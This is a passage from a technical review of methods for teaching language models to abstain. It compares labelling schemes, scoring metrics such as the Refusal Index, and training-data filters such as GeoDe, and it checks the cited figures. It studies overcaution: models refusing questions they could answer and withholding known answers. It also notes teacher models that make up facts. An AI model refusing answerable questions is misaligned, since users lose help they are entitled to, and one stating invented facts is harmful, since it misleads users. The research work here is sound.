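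Training only on clean questions gives a developer more accurate labels but teaches the model fewer kinds of reply. Every training example has either one right answer or an abstention, so none shows the model how to ask which reading the user meant, say that its answer was true as of a certain year, or report that experts disagree. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) provides examples of the first kind, with 5,653 ambiguous questions, each paired with its possible answers and a clarifying question. Without such examples, a model that knows both *Harry Potter* dates has practised only giving a single date or saying "I don't know", and neither reply tells the user that there are two dates.

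## How a labelling method is scored

To compare two labelling methods, researchers train a model on each set of labels and then ask both models new questions. They can grade the answers with an answer key, but to grade an abstention they also have to know whether the model could have answered, so the test questions need known/unknown labels too. Most studies make those labels with the same procedure that made the training labels, so the test doesn't reveal consistent errors in that procedure.

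Cheng and colleagues labelled their training and test questions in the same way. With this approach, if a grader rejects correct dates because of their format, the model learns to abstain on date questions, and the test labels then count those abstentions as justified.

Yang and colleagues separated labelling from testing a little more, because they based their test scores on a single greedy answer instead of ten samples. But they used the same prompt throughout, so if its wording caused the labeller to miss a fact the model knows, the test would miss it too.

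One way to keep test labels independent of the training procedure is to use the same labels for every model. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) describes benchmarks that treat questions drawn from Wikipedia as known, because training text usually includes Wikipedia, and add questions written to be unanswerable. However, these labels don't reflect what a particular model has retained. It seems better to keep separate labels for each model and check a sample of the test questions by hand, with different wordings.

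### The threshold can decide which model wins

Take a hundred test questions. The initial model gets 40 of them right in all ten samples, 30 right in some samples and 30 right in none. After training on one set of labels, a cautious model answers the first 40 correctly and abstains on everything else. A bolder model, trained on another set, also attempts the middle 30 and gets 20 right and 10 wrong. The truthful rate (correct answers plus justified abstentions) depends on the rule for the test labels:

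| | Cautious model | Bolder model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, wrong, abstained | 40, 0, 60 | 60, 10, 30 |
| Truthful rate if one right sample makes a question known | 70% | 90% |
| Truthful rate if all ten samples must be right | 100% | 90% |

Which model scores higher depends on the threshold, even though both models' replies stay the same. The model that answers more often gives 20 more correct answers and 10 more wrong ones, so a user should prefer it if a wrong answer does less than twice as much harm as a correct one does good. The test labels determine the winner without anyone having weighed that harm against that benefit.

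The share of known questions is also easy to mistake for accuracy. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment on TriviaQA, the initial model got 45.05 percent of test questions right ten times out of ten, and the model trained to abstain answered 28.57 percent correctly. Zhu and colleagues treat these figures as a drop in accuracy caused by the training, and cite it as evidence of needless refusal. But the first figure isn't an accuracy, because it leaves out even the questions the initial model got right nine times out of ten. The paired figures for Natural Questions, 24.65 and 15.93 percent, have the same problem.

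In Zhu and colleagues' own test, the same untrained model answered 54.0 percent of the TriviaQA questions correctly. The real fall was therefore probably closer to 25 points than 16, though the two groups used different prompts. The point about needless refusal still holds, but the number shouldn't be quoted as a loss of accuracy.

### The F1 reliability score

Because a model can raise its truthful rate on a hard test just by abstaining more, An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, score answering and abstaining separately and then combine the two scores. They count a question as known if the initial model answers it correctly, and sort the trained model's replies into five groups:

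| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known question | N₁ | N₂ | N₃ |
| Unknown question | no group | N₄ | N₅ |

An F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For answering, precision is the share of attempted questions that the model gets right, N₁/(N₁ + N₂ + N₄), and recall is the share of known questions that it gets right, N₁/(N₁ + N₂ + N₃). For abstaining, precision is the share of abstentions that fall on unknown questions, N₅/(N₃ + N₅), and recall is the share of unknown questions on which the model abstains, N₅/(N₄ + N₅). This gives

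F1(answer) = 2N₁ / (2N₁ + 2N₂ + N₃ + N₄)

F1(abstain) = 2N₅ / (N₃ + N₄ + 2N₅).

The reliability score is the harmonic mean of these two:

F1(reliability) = 2 · F1(answer) · F1(abstain) / (F1(answer) + F1(abstain)).

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two parts, so a model that always abstains or never abstains scores zero.

The score still depends on the threshold. With the lenient test labels, the cautious model above scores 0.70 and the bolder one 0.92. With the strict labels, the cautious model scores a perfect 1. The bolder model's score then depends on how the tester treats its 20 correct answers to "unknown" questions, because the table has no group for them. It scores 0.87 if the tester drops those answers and 0.70 if the tester counts them as wrong.

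On ParaRel, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 48.8 percent of the questions correctly before training and 59.4 percent after training with An and Xu's own method. At least 10.6 percent of the test questions therefore went from "unknown" to correctly answered. This is the best possible outcome for a question, but it does not raise the score. An and Xu acknowledge that the score works only for comparing training methods, since the tester has to know what the model knew before training.

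### Scores that need no known/unknown labels

A tester can avoid using the labels by counting only correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. *Trust or Abstain?* (2026) uses the simplest version, which scores a correct answer as 1, a wrong answer as −1 and an abstention as 0. This is the break-even rule with L = 1.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection Improves Reliability*, wanted a score that reflects the user's experience, because a more honest model doesn't necessarily help more or make fewer mistakes. They average two quantities, the share of correct answers and the share of replies that aren't wrong, and give the second more weight the more often the model answers. If c is the share of correct answers and a the share of questions answered, their formula simplifies to

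reliability = c + a − a².

The last two terms grow until the model answers half of the questions. Below that point, replacing an abstention with a wrong answer raises the score. An and Xu give the extreme case, a test containing only questions the model can't answer. A model that abstains on all of them scores 0, and one that makes up answers to half of them scores 0.25. An and Xu's own score isn't properly defined on this test because there are no known questions, so they use only its abstention part. *Twin Worlds* (2026) still reports the older score as a complementary measure.

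The Truthful Helpfulness Score, which Zhu and colleagues introduced along with their training method, CRaFT, doesn't have this flaw. They plot each model as a point, with its share of correct answers on one axis and its share of wrong answers on the other. The score is the area of the triangle between the origin, the initial model and the trained model, divided by the largest area possible. Write c₀ and w₀ for the initial model's correct and wrong shares, and c and w for the trained model's. Then

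THS = (c·w₀ − w·c₀) / w₀ = c − w · (c₀/w₀).

The score is the break-even score with L set to the initial model's ratio of correct to wrong answers. The initial model and a model that always abstains both score 0, and a model that answers everything correctly scores 1. *GRAIT* uses the same formula.

To compare this score with older ones, Zhu and colleagues constructed an initial model that gets 50 questions right and 50 wrong, and two trained versions of it. The truthful rates and F1 scores below follow from their counts:

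| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Initially right: now right, wrong, abstained | 30, 10, 10 | 25, 10, 15 |
| Initially wrong: now right, wrong, abstained | 0, 10, 40 | 5, 5, 40 |
| All questions: correct, wrong | 30, 20 | 30, 15 |
| Yang and colleagues' honesty score | 0.800 | 0.794 |
| Xu and colleagues' reliability | 0.550 | 0.548 |
| Truthful rate | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| F1 reliability, newly correct answers dropped | 0.69 | 0.66 |
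| Truthful Helpfulness Score | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Model 2 is better for a user because it gives as many correct answers as Model 1 and five fewer wrong ones. Only the Truthful Helpfulness Score ranks it first. Zhu and colleagues list truthful rates of 0.80 and 0.75, but those figures count wrong answers to initially known questions as truthful. By Cheng and colleagues' definition, the two models tie. The honesty and F1 scores put Model 1 ahead mainly because Model 2 withholds five more answers that the initial model had. That difference helps show how well the labels preserved the model's knowledge, but it's a poor guide to which model to release.

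The main weakness of the Truthful Helpfulness Score is that L depends on the initial model's performance and ignores users and the harm of mistakes. If the initial model answers every question, L/(1 + L) equals its accuracy, so a trained model gains by attempting a question only if it is more likely to be right than the initial model was on average. From Zhu and colleagues' figures for the initial Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one wrong answer cancels about 0.7 correct answers on Natural Questions, 2.0 on TriviaQA and 4.1 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The penalty is therefore smallest on the hardest questions, where abstention matters most. Scores for different initial models also aren't comparable, because each has its own L.

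The score also rises when a model becomes more accurate. After ordinary fine-tuning, the same Llama model got 69.5 percent of MMLU questions right instead of 66.8, which gave it a score of 0.08 even though it never abstained. Computing the score requires a grader but no known/unknown labels. If the grader rejects correct dates, a model that abstains on every date question scores higher than one that answers them.

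### The Refusal Index

All of these scores mix the ability to tell which questions are risky with the ability to choose how much risk to accept. The Refusal Index (Pan et al., ICLR 2026) is meant to measure only the first. It is Spearman's rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of getting that question wrong. The index is 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if its refusals are unrelated to its errors.

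Estimating both probabilities directly would take many samples per question. Pan and colleagues use two passes instead:

1. Ask every question with a prompt that allows the model to refuse, and grade each reply as correct, wrong or refused.
2. Ask the refused questions again with a prompt that requires an answer, and grade those answers.
3. Count the questions in four groups: refused and wrong, refused and right, answered and wrong, answered and right. For a refused question, "right" and "wrong" refer to the second pass.
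4. Find the correlation that best explains the four counts.

Step 4 needs an assumption, because each question yields one decision and not a probability. Pan and colleagues assume that every question has two hidden scores, one for refusal and one for error, which follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The model refuses when the first score passes a cut-off and errs when the second passes another. The overall refusal and error rates fix the two cut-offs, which leaves ρ to be chosen so that the counts are as likely as possible. The index is then

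RI = (6/π) · arcsin(ρ/2).

Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 questions and would get 50 wrong if it had to answer them all. The index is 0 if 25 of the refused questions are ones it would get wrong, 0.57 (with ρ = 0.59) if 35 are, and 1 if all 50 are.

Pan and colleagues defend the normal distribution by comparing its fit with three alternatives. This is weak support because, once the refusal and error rates are fixed, the four counts contain only one free number, which most such distributions can match. A better check was to sample 100 responses to each question and measure how well the frequency of answering predicted correctness. Across language models, the index had a correlation of 0.85 with this measurement, which requires far more sampling.

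They also gave five models four prompts that encouraged more or less refusal. The index varied by 9 percent of its average value, compared with 19 percent for accuracy on attempted questions and 22 percent for an F-score that combines that accuracy with accuracy on all questions. Telling a model to be cautious changes how often it refuses but has little effect on how well it chooses what to refuse.

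On SimpleQA, the 16 models scored between 0.12 and 0.52. They date from 2024 and 2025, so the results don't describe the current strongest models. Half of them are:

| Model | Correct | Refused | Accuracy when answering | Refusal Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9% | 85% | 58% | 0.52 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 93% | 37% | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5% | 74% | 20% | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 16% | 50% | 32% | 0.42 |
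| Qwen3-235B | 38% | 36% | 59% | 0.33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 6% | 36% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 42% | 32% | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 41% | 14% | 0.12 |

Accuracy explained only about a quarter of the variation in the index, and model size wasn't strongly related to it either. The developer mattered more. The Claude models and most Qwen models scored higher than expected from their accuracy, and the Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM models scored lower. Some differences are too small to trust, such as the one between Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5-72B, whose 95 percent intervals overlap. The reported value for Gemma-3-12B, 0.25, lies outside its own interval of −0.07 to 0.19, so at least one of those numbers must be wrong.

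The index also ranks models less consistently than its designers suggest. Across eight test settings, its rankings agreed at 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.87 for rankings by the share of correct answers. The index did better than the other scores only after the researchers statistically removed the effects of accuracy and refusal rate. A model can also have a high index without being useful. Claude 3.5 Haiku has nearly twice GPT-4.1's index but answered one question in fifty correctly, while GPT-4.1 answered one in three.

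The index has an advantage for comparing labelling methods because it checks a trained model's refusals against what that same model can answer now, not against labels from the initial model, which can go out of date. But the second pass requires the model to answer when told to, and a model that has learned from thousands of examples to say "I don't know" may keep saying it. Pan and colleagues count a refusal in the second pass as a wrong answer, so a model that kept refusing questions it knew would get credit for those refusals. The 16 models they tested were general chat models, not models fine-tuned on competing sets of known/unknown labels.

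## Leaving borderline questions out of the training data

Known/unknown labels are least reliable for questions that the initial model answers correctly only some of the time. Most question datasets are much larger than fine-tuning requires, so a developer can drop the doubtful questions and train on the rest. Researchers have tried several filters, which use different criteria for which questions are doubtful.

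### Similar questions with opposite targets

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two questions about airports. The initial model correctly answers "Chicago" when asked which city Chicago O'Hare International Airport is in. It gives the same answer for Chicago Rockford International Airport, which is in Rockford. The usual procedure then makes "Chicago" the target for the first question and "I don't know" the target for the second, although the model's activations for the two are nearly identical. Zhu and colleagues call this a static conflict. They think it causes needless refusals, because a model that learns to abstain on the Rockford question will tend to abstain on the O'Hare question too. (Their method, CRaFT, has a second stage for conflicts that arise as the model's knowledge changes during training.)

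They measure static conflict with the conflict rate for similar samples. Let U be the unknown questions in the training data, K the known ones, and rᵢ the model's last-layer activation for question i. The rate is the share of unknown questions that closely resemble at least one known question:

CRSS = (1/|U|) Σᵢ 1[maxⱼ cos(rᵢ, rⱼ) > τ],

where i runs over U, j runs over K, and τ is a similarity threshold such as 0.97. Adding known questions can raise this rate but never lower it, so it is only comparable between training sets with equally many known questions. A high rate also doesn't mean that the labels are wrong. Both airport labels are accurate, and the conflict arises because the model can't tell the two cases apart.

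### Three filters

The simplest filter is R-Tuning-01, which An and colleagues compare with their own method. They sample ten answers to each question and keep the question only if all ten are right or all ten are wrong. A question that the model answers correctly with probability p stays in the training data with probability p¹⁰ + (1 − p)¹⁰, which is 35 percent when p is 0.9 or 0.1 and 0.2 percent when p is 0.5.

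Zhu and colleagues select questions by certainty as well as correctness. For multiple-choice questions, certainty is the negative entropy of the option probabilities, Σ p ln p, which runs from −1.39 when four options are equally likely to 0 when one option has all the probability. For open questions, they sample ten answers, convert each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and use the average similarity over all pairs as the certainty. They first divide the questions into known and unknown by correctness, then keep the known questions with the highest certainty and the unknown questions with the lowest.

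An and colleagues' own method, GeoDe (short for geometric denoising), uses a probe:

1. Ask the initial model 10,000 TriviaQA questions and grade its answers.
2. Fit a logistic regression that predicts correctness from the last-layer activation x. One version reads x at the end of the question, the other at the end of the model's answer.
3. Run the model on the remaining 77,600 or so questions and compute each one's signed distance from the probe's dividing line, d(x) = (w·x + b) / ‖w‖.
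4. Keep the quarter of the questions with the largest |d(x)|.
5. If d(x) is positive, use the reference answer as the target. If it is negative, use "I don't know".
6. Fine-tune the model on these targets.

The paper writes the distance with an absolute value in the numerator, but step 5 needs the sign. The probe's predicted probability is σ(‖w‖·d(x)), so the questions farthest from the line are those with predictions closest to 0 or 1.

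The filters treat the airport questions differently. Suppose the model confidently answers "Chicago" to both every time, and both activations lie far out on the known side of the probe's line:

| Filter | Target for O'Hare | Target for Rockford |
|---|---|---|
| None | "Chicago" | "I don't know" |
| Ten tries | "Chicago" | "I don't know" |
| Certainty | "Chicago" | Question dropped |
| GeoDe | "Chicago" | "Rockford" |

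The ten-tries filter removes labels that depend on luck, but it doesn't resolve this conflict. The certainty filter does, by leaving the confident mistake out of the training data. GeoDe gives both questions the same label, but in this case it trains the model to state a fact it doesn't know, which Schulman warned against.

### What the certainty filter changed

Zhu and colleagues tested the certainty filter without CRaFT's second stage. The table compares it with plain correctness labels, giving the figure for plain labels first. The score is their Truthful Helpfulness Score, multiplied by 100:

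| Model and test | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, MMLU | 44.5 → 39.7 | 39.6 → 31.0 | 11.3 → 13.0 |
| LLaMA2-7B, ARC-Challenge | 55.8 → 51.4 | 38.1 → 32.3 | 11.1 → 13.5 |
| LLaMA2-7B, TriviaQA | 41.3 → 45.2 | 18.3 → 20.5 | 19.7 → 21.1 |
| LLaMA2-7B, Natural Questions | 16.2 → 21.2 | 27.6 → 38.8 | 4.7 → 5.2 |
| LLaMA3-8B, MMLU | 63.9 → 57.5 | 21.6 → 15.3 | 20.4 → 27.2 |
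| LLaMA3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 79.4 → 75.8 | 16.2 → 14.9 | 12.2 → 13.9 |
| LLaMA3-8B, TriviaQA | 45.4 → 49.1 | 13.2 → 18.0 | 18.8 → 12.8 |
| LLaMA3-8B, Natural Questions | 17.2 → 22.3 | 25.6 → 41.6 | −0.1 → −5.8 |

The paper reports significant gains on both multiple-choice and open questions, but LLaMA3-8B's score fell by about six points on each open-question test. The results also don't fit the theory very well. If static conflict causes needless refusals, removing it should make the model refuse less. That happened on open questions, but both models refused more on multiple-choice questions. LLaMA3-8B's refusals on MMLU nearly doubled, from 14.5 to 27.2 percent.

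For LLaMA3-8B, most of the change looks like a shift in caution. On MMLU, it gave 6.4 fewer correct answers and 6.3 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a correct one gains (L = 1 in the break-even rule), the filter made almost no difference on MMLU: the model scored 42.2 points per hundred questions with it and 42.3 without it. By the same measure, the filter made LLaMA3-8B worse on the other three tests, but LLaMA2-7B improved on three of its four.

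The sizes of the question pools may explain why results on the two kinds of test moved in opposite directions. Zhu and colleagues always trained on four refusals for each answer, with 1,000 answers and 4,000 refusals for MMLU, and 2,000 and 8,000 for TriviaQA. LLaMA3-8B's correctness was below 0.5 on 5,175 MMLU training questions and 42,457 TriviaQA ones. If 0.5 was the threshold, the filter kept 77 percent of the unknown MMLU questions but only 11 percent of the known ones. The MMLU refusals were therefore mostly the same with or without the filter, while the answers came only from questions on which the model was very certain. Training on those answers would teach it to answer only when certain. On TriviaQA, the filter kept only 19 percent of the unknown questions, those with the most scattered answers. The model then had no practice in abstaining where it is confidently wrong, and its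 wrong answers increased.

*GRAIT* supports the first half of this explanation. Choosing the known examples with the highest accuracy, instead of choosing them at random, reduced both correct and wrong answers on MMLU and ARC-Challenge. On ARC-Challenge, which was not in the training data, correct answers fell from 78.7 to 70.2 percent and wrong answers from 15.6 to 8.7 percent. *GRAIT* suggests that known questions with low accuracy resemble the unknown ones, so including them makes refusal harder to learn.

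*GRAIT* also shows how much these scores depend on the training method. For TriviaQA, Zhu and colleagues updated all of LLaMA3-8B's weights, and the model scored 18.8 with plain labels and 21.5 with the full CRaFT method. When the *GRAIT* researchers repeated the comparison with LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, the scores were −0.5 and 2.0. CRaFT's lead was about the same, but both scores were more than 19 points lower.

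### GeoDe against simpler labels

GeoDe takes its labels from a probe and also drops questions using a distance filter. To separate the effects of these two changes, An and colleagues include a baseline called Probe-Tuning, which uses the probe's labels without the filter.

They credit the baseline to *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), which applied a probe to long replies. The researchers split a model's own biographies, plot summaries and medical definitions into separate claims, and kept those that the probe predicted to be true. They combined these claims into a new training target, or used a refusal if none were left. In all nine combinations of model and subject, this produced more factual models than keeping the claims that a reference document supported. For Mistral-7B on biographies, 76.6 percent of claims were correct with the probe and 69.5 percent with the reference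 document. Both methods kept the same number of claims, so the length of the targets doesn't explain the result.

An and colleagues apply the probe's labels to whole questions instead. Their F1 reliability scores, multiplied by 100, were:

| Labels | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ (science exams) | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B** | | | | |
| Plain R-Tuning | 74.4 | 58.7 | 63.5 | 25.4 |
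| Probe at question, unfiltered | 75.7 | 62.5 | 64.5 | 22.6 |
| Probe at question, GeoDe | 77.1 | 64.0 | 68.3 | 30.7 |
| Probe at answer, unfiltered | 73.4 | 56.9 | 66.1 | 30.9 |
| Probe at answer, GeoDe | 76.7 | 63.3 | 69.3 | 31.2 |
| **Qwen3-8B** | | | | |
| Plain R-Tuning | 75.0 | 58.7 | 59.3 | 21.0 |
| Ten-tries filter | 76.2 | 60.0 | | |
| Probe at question, unfiltered | 73.3 | 59.4 | 58.5 | 21.0 |
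| Probe at question, GeoDe | 77.6 | 61.6 | 59.8 | 21.7 |
| Probe at answer, unfiltered | 74.1 | 58.1 | 60.0 | 20.6 |
| Probe at answer, GeoDe | 75.6 | 60.0 | 61.6 | 22.8 |

Unfiltered probe labels had mixed results on the other tests as well as on TriviaQA. Overall, training on them gave higher scores than plain R-Tuning in seven of sixteen comparisons, lower scores in eight and the same score in one. Adding the distance filter gave higher scores than plain R-Tuning in all sixteen, so the benefit comes from choosing which questions to keep.

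Choosing which questions to leave out may not require a probe. The paper calls the ten-tries filter inferior to GeoDe, but on Qwen3-8B the filter beat the answer version on TriviaQA (76.2 against 75.6) and tied with it on Natural Questions. The question version beat the filter by about 1.5 points on each dataset, but these are averages over three runs with no measure of spread, so even that lead is uncertain. The question version does need much less computation. It takes 10,000 graded answers and one reading of each remaining question, whereas ten tries at every remaining question would take about 776,000 answers.

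GeoDe did not always beat plain R-Tuning either. On Natural Questions, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B scored 53.8 with GeoDe and 54.1 with R-Tuning, although the paper describes GeoDe as better on all four tests at that size.

An and colleagues report correct and wrong answers separately for a test in which the prompt included a passage containing the answer. With the probe at the answer, the filter raised correct answers from 54.8 to 55.8 percent and lowered wrong ones from 11.9 to 9.2 percent. With the probe at the question, wrong answers fell from 13.0 to 9.2 percent, but correct ones fell from 67.3 to 51.5 percent. That trade is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as a correct answer does good. The F1 reliability score still rose slightly, from 61.0 to 61.8.

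### Far from the line and near it

To test whether distance matters, An and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on three groups of equal size: the quarter of the questions farthest from the line, a quarter from the middle of the ranking, and the nearest quarter. The reliability scores were:

| Questions used | Probe at question, TriviaQA | Probe at question, Natural Questions | Probe at answer, TriviaQA | Probe at answer, Natural Questions |
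|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farthest | 77.6 | 61.6 | 75.6 | 60.0 |
| Middle | 74.6 | 58.4 | 74.1 | 58.1 |
| Nearest | 73.2 | 58.0 | 70.5 | 56.6 |

The middle scores for the answer version and their component scores are identical to those of the unfiltered probe labels in the main results, which suggests that someone copied a row by mistake. They should be checked, but the comparison between farthest and nearest doesn't depend on that row.

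The model trained on the nearest quarter of the questions scored 73.2 on TriviaQA, almost the same as with unfiltered probe labels (73.3). This is surprising because when the researchers sorted the questions into ten groups by distance, the probe's AUROC in the nearest group was below 0.6, only a little better than chance.

An and colleagues attribute the lower scores near the line to contradictory training signals. This explanation fits labels from graded answers better than it fits GeoDe's own. GeoDe labels each question by which side of the line it falls on, so its labels follow a consistent rule that the model can in principle learn from its own activations, even where the rule predicts correctness badly. This could be why the model still learned something useful from the questions nearest the line. But near the line, a tiny difference in activation reverses the label, which makes the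 rule harder to learn.

They also varied the share of questions kept, using the question version on Qwen3-8B:

| Share kept | Approximate number of questions | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 4,900 | 68.1 | 52.6 | 51.6 |
| 12.5% | 9,700 | 73.4 | 57.4 | 61.9 |
| 25% | 19,400 | 77.6 | 61.6 | 59.8 |
| 50% | 38,800 | 75.6 | 59.4 | 59.6 |
| 75% | 58,200 | 75.4 | 58.9 | 59.9 |

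Keeping a smaller share of the questions gives cleaner labels but also less data, and this test can't separate the two effects. Drawing the same number of questions from each pool would have fixed this. The headline result for TriviaQA uses the share that scored best on the same test questions, which probably inflates it a little. GeoDe would have scored below the ten-tries filter with half of the questions kept.

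### The mix of answers and refusals

Filtering can change how many refusals the training data contain, and that alone changes how often the trained model answers. In a separate experiment, An and colleagues fixed the training set at 20,000 questions and varied the share whose target was an answer rather than a refusal. As that share rose, the trained model gave more correct answers and more wrong ones. The effect was stronger on TriviaQA and SciQ than on the harder Natural Questions and SimpleQA.

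A short calculation shows how the mix acts as a hidden threshold. Let π be the share of known questions in the original pool and s their share in the training data. Let p be the chance that a question is known, judging by everything the model can detect about it. Changing the mix multiplies the odds of "known" that the model learns, so an ideal learner gives an answer only when

p/(1 − p) > [π/(1 − π)] / [s/(1 − s)].

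The right-hand side corresponds to L in the break-even rule. With Zhu and colleagues' four refusals per answer, s is 0.2. At a threshold of 0.5, π for LLaMA3-8B is about 0.63 on MMLU and 0.52 on TriviaQA. The mix is therefore equivalent to a penalty of about 6.9 on MMLU and 4.3 on TriviaQA, so the model should answer only when p is above 0.87 on MMLU and 0.81 on TriviaQA. Real fine-tuning falls well short of this ideal, since the model trained on plain labels still answered 85.5 percent of the MMLU questions.

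Results from different papers are also hard to compare because their training data mix answers and refusals in different proportions. An and colleagues' plain R-Tuning takes questions at random, and Llama-3-8B answers about 66 percent of the TriviaQA training questions correctly, so its data should contain roughly two answers for every refusal. Zhu and colleagues' plain baseline for the same model and dataset has one answer for every four refusals, so the two ratios differ by a factor of almost eight.

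The same problem affects GeoDe's comparisons. The farthest quarter could contain mostly answers or mostly refusals, depending on how the activations are spread around the line, and An and colleagues don't report which. Some of the difference between training on the farthest questions and training on the nearest could therefore come from the mix of answers and refusals. A fair test would hold the mix and the number of questions constant, as *GRAIT* did when it compared ways of choosing known examples. It would also compare the models at the same refusal rate, because a filter can change how often a model refuses even when the mix stays fixed.

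### What the model no longer practises

Borderline questions are common. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* sorts the facts in one dataset into four levels of knowledge, classing 24 percent as highly known, 36 percent as unknown, and the remaining 40 percent in between. A strict filter would discard most of that 40 percent, but users will still ask such questions.

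If a model trains only on questions it always or never gets right, the data don't determine where between those extremes it should start to abstain. Answering whenever p is above 0.2 fits such data as well as answering only when p is at least 0.8. The threshold the model learns then depends on the mix of targets and other details of training rather than on the harm of a mistake. Yang and colleagues' Multisample method instead uses borderline questions to teach the model how often it should answer.

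A filter based on a probe may also remove the questions that most need separate labels for each model. When Kadavath and colleagues compared two models on questions that only one of them could answer, the average predictions were all between 0.41 and 0.48. Those averages are close to a dividing line at 0.5, so GeoDe would probably drop many such questions. The remaining questions would be easy or hard for most models, so the training data would reflect general difficulty more than what a particular model knows.

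Borderline questions can also stay in the data if the labels apply to answers instead of questions. An and Xu do this with reinforcement learning. Their model writes ten answers to a question and marks each one "sure" or "unsure". It earns a reward for "sure" only if at least half of the ten answers have the same meaning. One question can then supply both a well-supported answer marked "sure" and a stray guess marked "unsure", so nobody has to decide whether the model knows the answer.

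## Labels taken from another model or from people

Cheng and colleagues needed almost 790,000 sampled answers to label their training questions for one model, and would need as many again for a new model. A developer can avoid this work by borrowing labels, but these describe what another model or person knows rather than what the developer's own model knows. Many published datasets are available. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models abstain when they should, shortlisted 82 datasets on abstention, refusal and uncertainty. A developer can also fine-tune on a stronger model's replies, including its refusals, or ask people which questions a model should be able to answer.

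### When teacher and student know different things

Call the source of the labels the teacher and the model in training the student. If the teacher answers what it knows and abstains on the rest, there are four cases:

| | Student knows the answer | Student doesn't know the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Teacher knows the answer** | The target is an answer, and the student practises recalling it | The target is an answer the student lacks, and the student practises guessing |
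| **Teacher doesn't know the answer** | The target is an abstention, and the student learns to withhold what it knows | The target is an abstention, as it should be |

Schulman's Han Solo example covers both harmful cases, one where the newer model is the teacher and one where the older model is. When one model knows more than the other, some labels will inevitably be wrong for the student. If the teacher knows the answers to a share p_T of the questions and the student to a share p_S, at least a share |p_T − p_S| of the labels will be wrong for the student, however much their knowledge overlaps.

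Real teacher models also make up answers. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) looks at questions that student models answered correctly by majority vote before training on a teacher's outputs but incorrectly afterwards. On factual questions, it attributes most of these failures to overconfidence picked up from the teacher.

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, tested a teacher that knows more than its student. Their student was Llama-2 7B, and their teacher was the same model with retrieved documents in its prompt, so the two differed only in the information available to them. They trained on biographies of 500 people and tested on 183 others:

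| Model | Correct claims per biography | Wrong claims per biography | Average share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before fine-tuning | 14.4 | 22.0 | 39.1% |
| Teacher | 18.6 | 15.9 | 55.4% |
| Student fine-tuned on its own biographies | 13.4 | 21.8 | 37.9% |
| Student fine-tuned on the teacher's biographies | 13.5 | 23.7 | 35.7% |
| Student trained to prefer its own more accurate biographies | 15.4 | 20.7 | 41.6% |
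| Student trained to prefer the teacher's biographies to its own | 12.7 | 34.9 | 23.5% |

The teacher's biographies were much more accurate than the student's, but training on them made the student less accurate. The drop was only about two points with supervised fine-tuning. It was large with preference training, but the student also wrote more, about 48 claims per biography instead of 37. It may have learned to write at the length and level of detail of someone who can consult documents, which is still undesirable in a model that can't.

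### Llama 2 trained on other models' labels

When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on borrowed labels, the labels came from Mistral-7B-Instruct and Baichuan2-7B-chat under the same ten-out-of-ten rule. The test labels were still Llama 2's own. As percentages of all TriviaQA test questions, the results were:

| Source of the training labels | Correct answers | Justified abstentions | Withheld answers | Wrong answers | Truthful rate |
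|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 itself | 28.57 | 46.19 | 19.24 | 6.00 | 74.75 |
| Mistral | 18.35 | 50.65 | 27.68 | 3.31 | 69.00 |
| Baichuan | 8.85 | 53.07 | 36.37 | 1.71 | 61.92 |
| None (always abstaining) | 0 | 54.95 | 45.05 | 0 | 54.95 |

They concluded that a model needs labels of its own to learn when to abstain. But the borrowed datasets also contained many abstentions, so the test changed two things at once: whose knowledge the labels described, and how many of the targets were abstentions. (Mistral and Baichuan don't necessarily know less than Llama 2. The ten-out-of-ten rule also produces more "unknown" labels for a model whose samples vary more.)

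The number of abstentions probably explains most of the drop. With Baichuan's labels, the model abstained on 89 percent of the questions, though only 55 percent were unknown to it. Even if those abstentions had covered every unknown question, the model would still have refused 34 percent of all questions despite knowing the answers, so its truthful rate could not have exceeded 65.5 percent.

A standard calculation from signal detection theory gives a rough idea of how well each model chose. Let h be the share of unknown questions on which the model abstains, and f the share of known ones. Suppose the model abstains whenever some hidden score passes a cut-off, and the scores for known and unknown questions follow two normal distributions with the same spread. The distance between the two distributions is then

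d′ = Φ⁻¹(h) − Φ⁻¹(f),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. A more cautious model has a lower cut-off but the same d′. From Cheng and colleagues' figures, d′ is 1.18 with Llama 2's own labels, 1.13 with Mistral's and 0.95 with Baichuan's. If the model trained on its own labels had kept its d′ and abstained on 89 percent of the questions, its truthful rate would have been about 63 percent. So roughly nine tenths of the drop with Baichuan's labels comes from abstaining more, and one tenth from choosing worse. The assumption of equal spread may be wrong, and there was only one training run per dataset, but the test is weak evidence that borrowed labels do harm by describing the wrong model.

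### A fairer test

To isolate the mismatch, an experimenter could:

1. Label one pool of questions twice, once for the student and once for the teacher.
2. Draw a training set from each version, with the same number of answers and the same number of abstentions in both.
3. Use the reference answer wherever the target is an answer, so that the two sets don't also differ in who wrote the answers.
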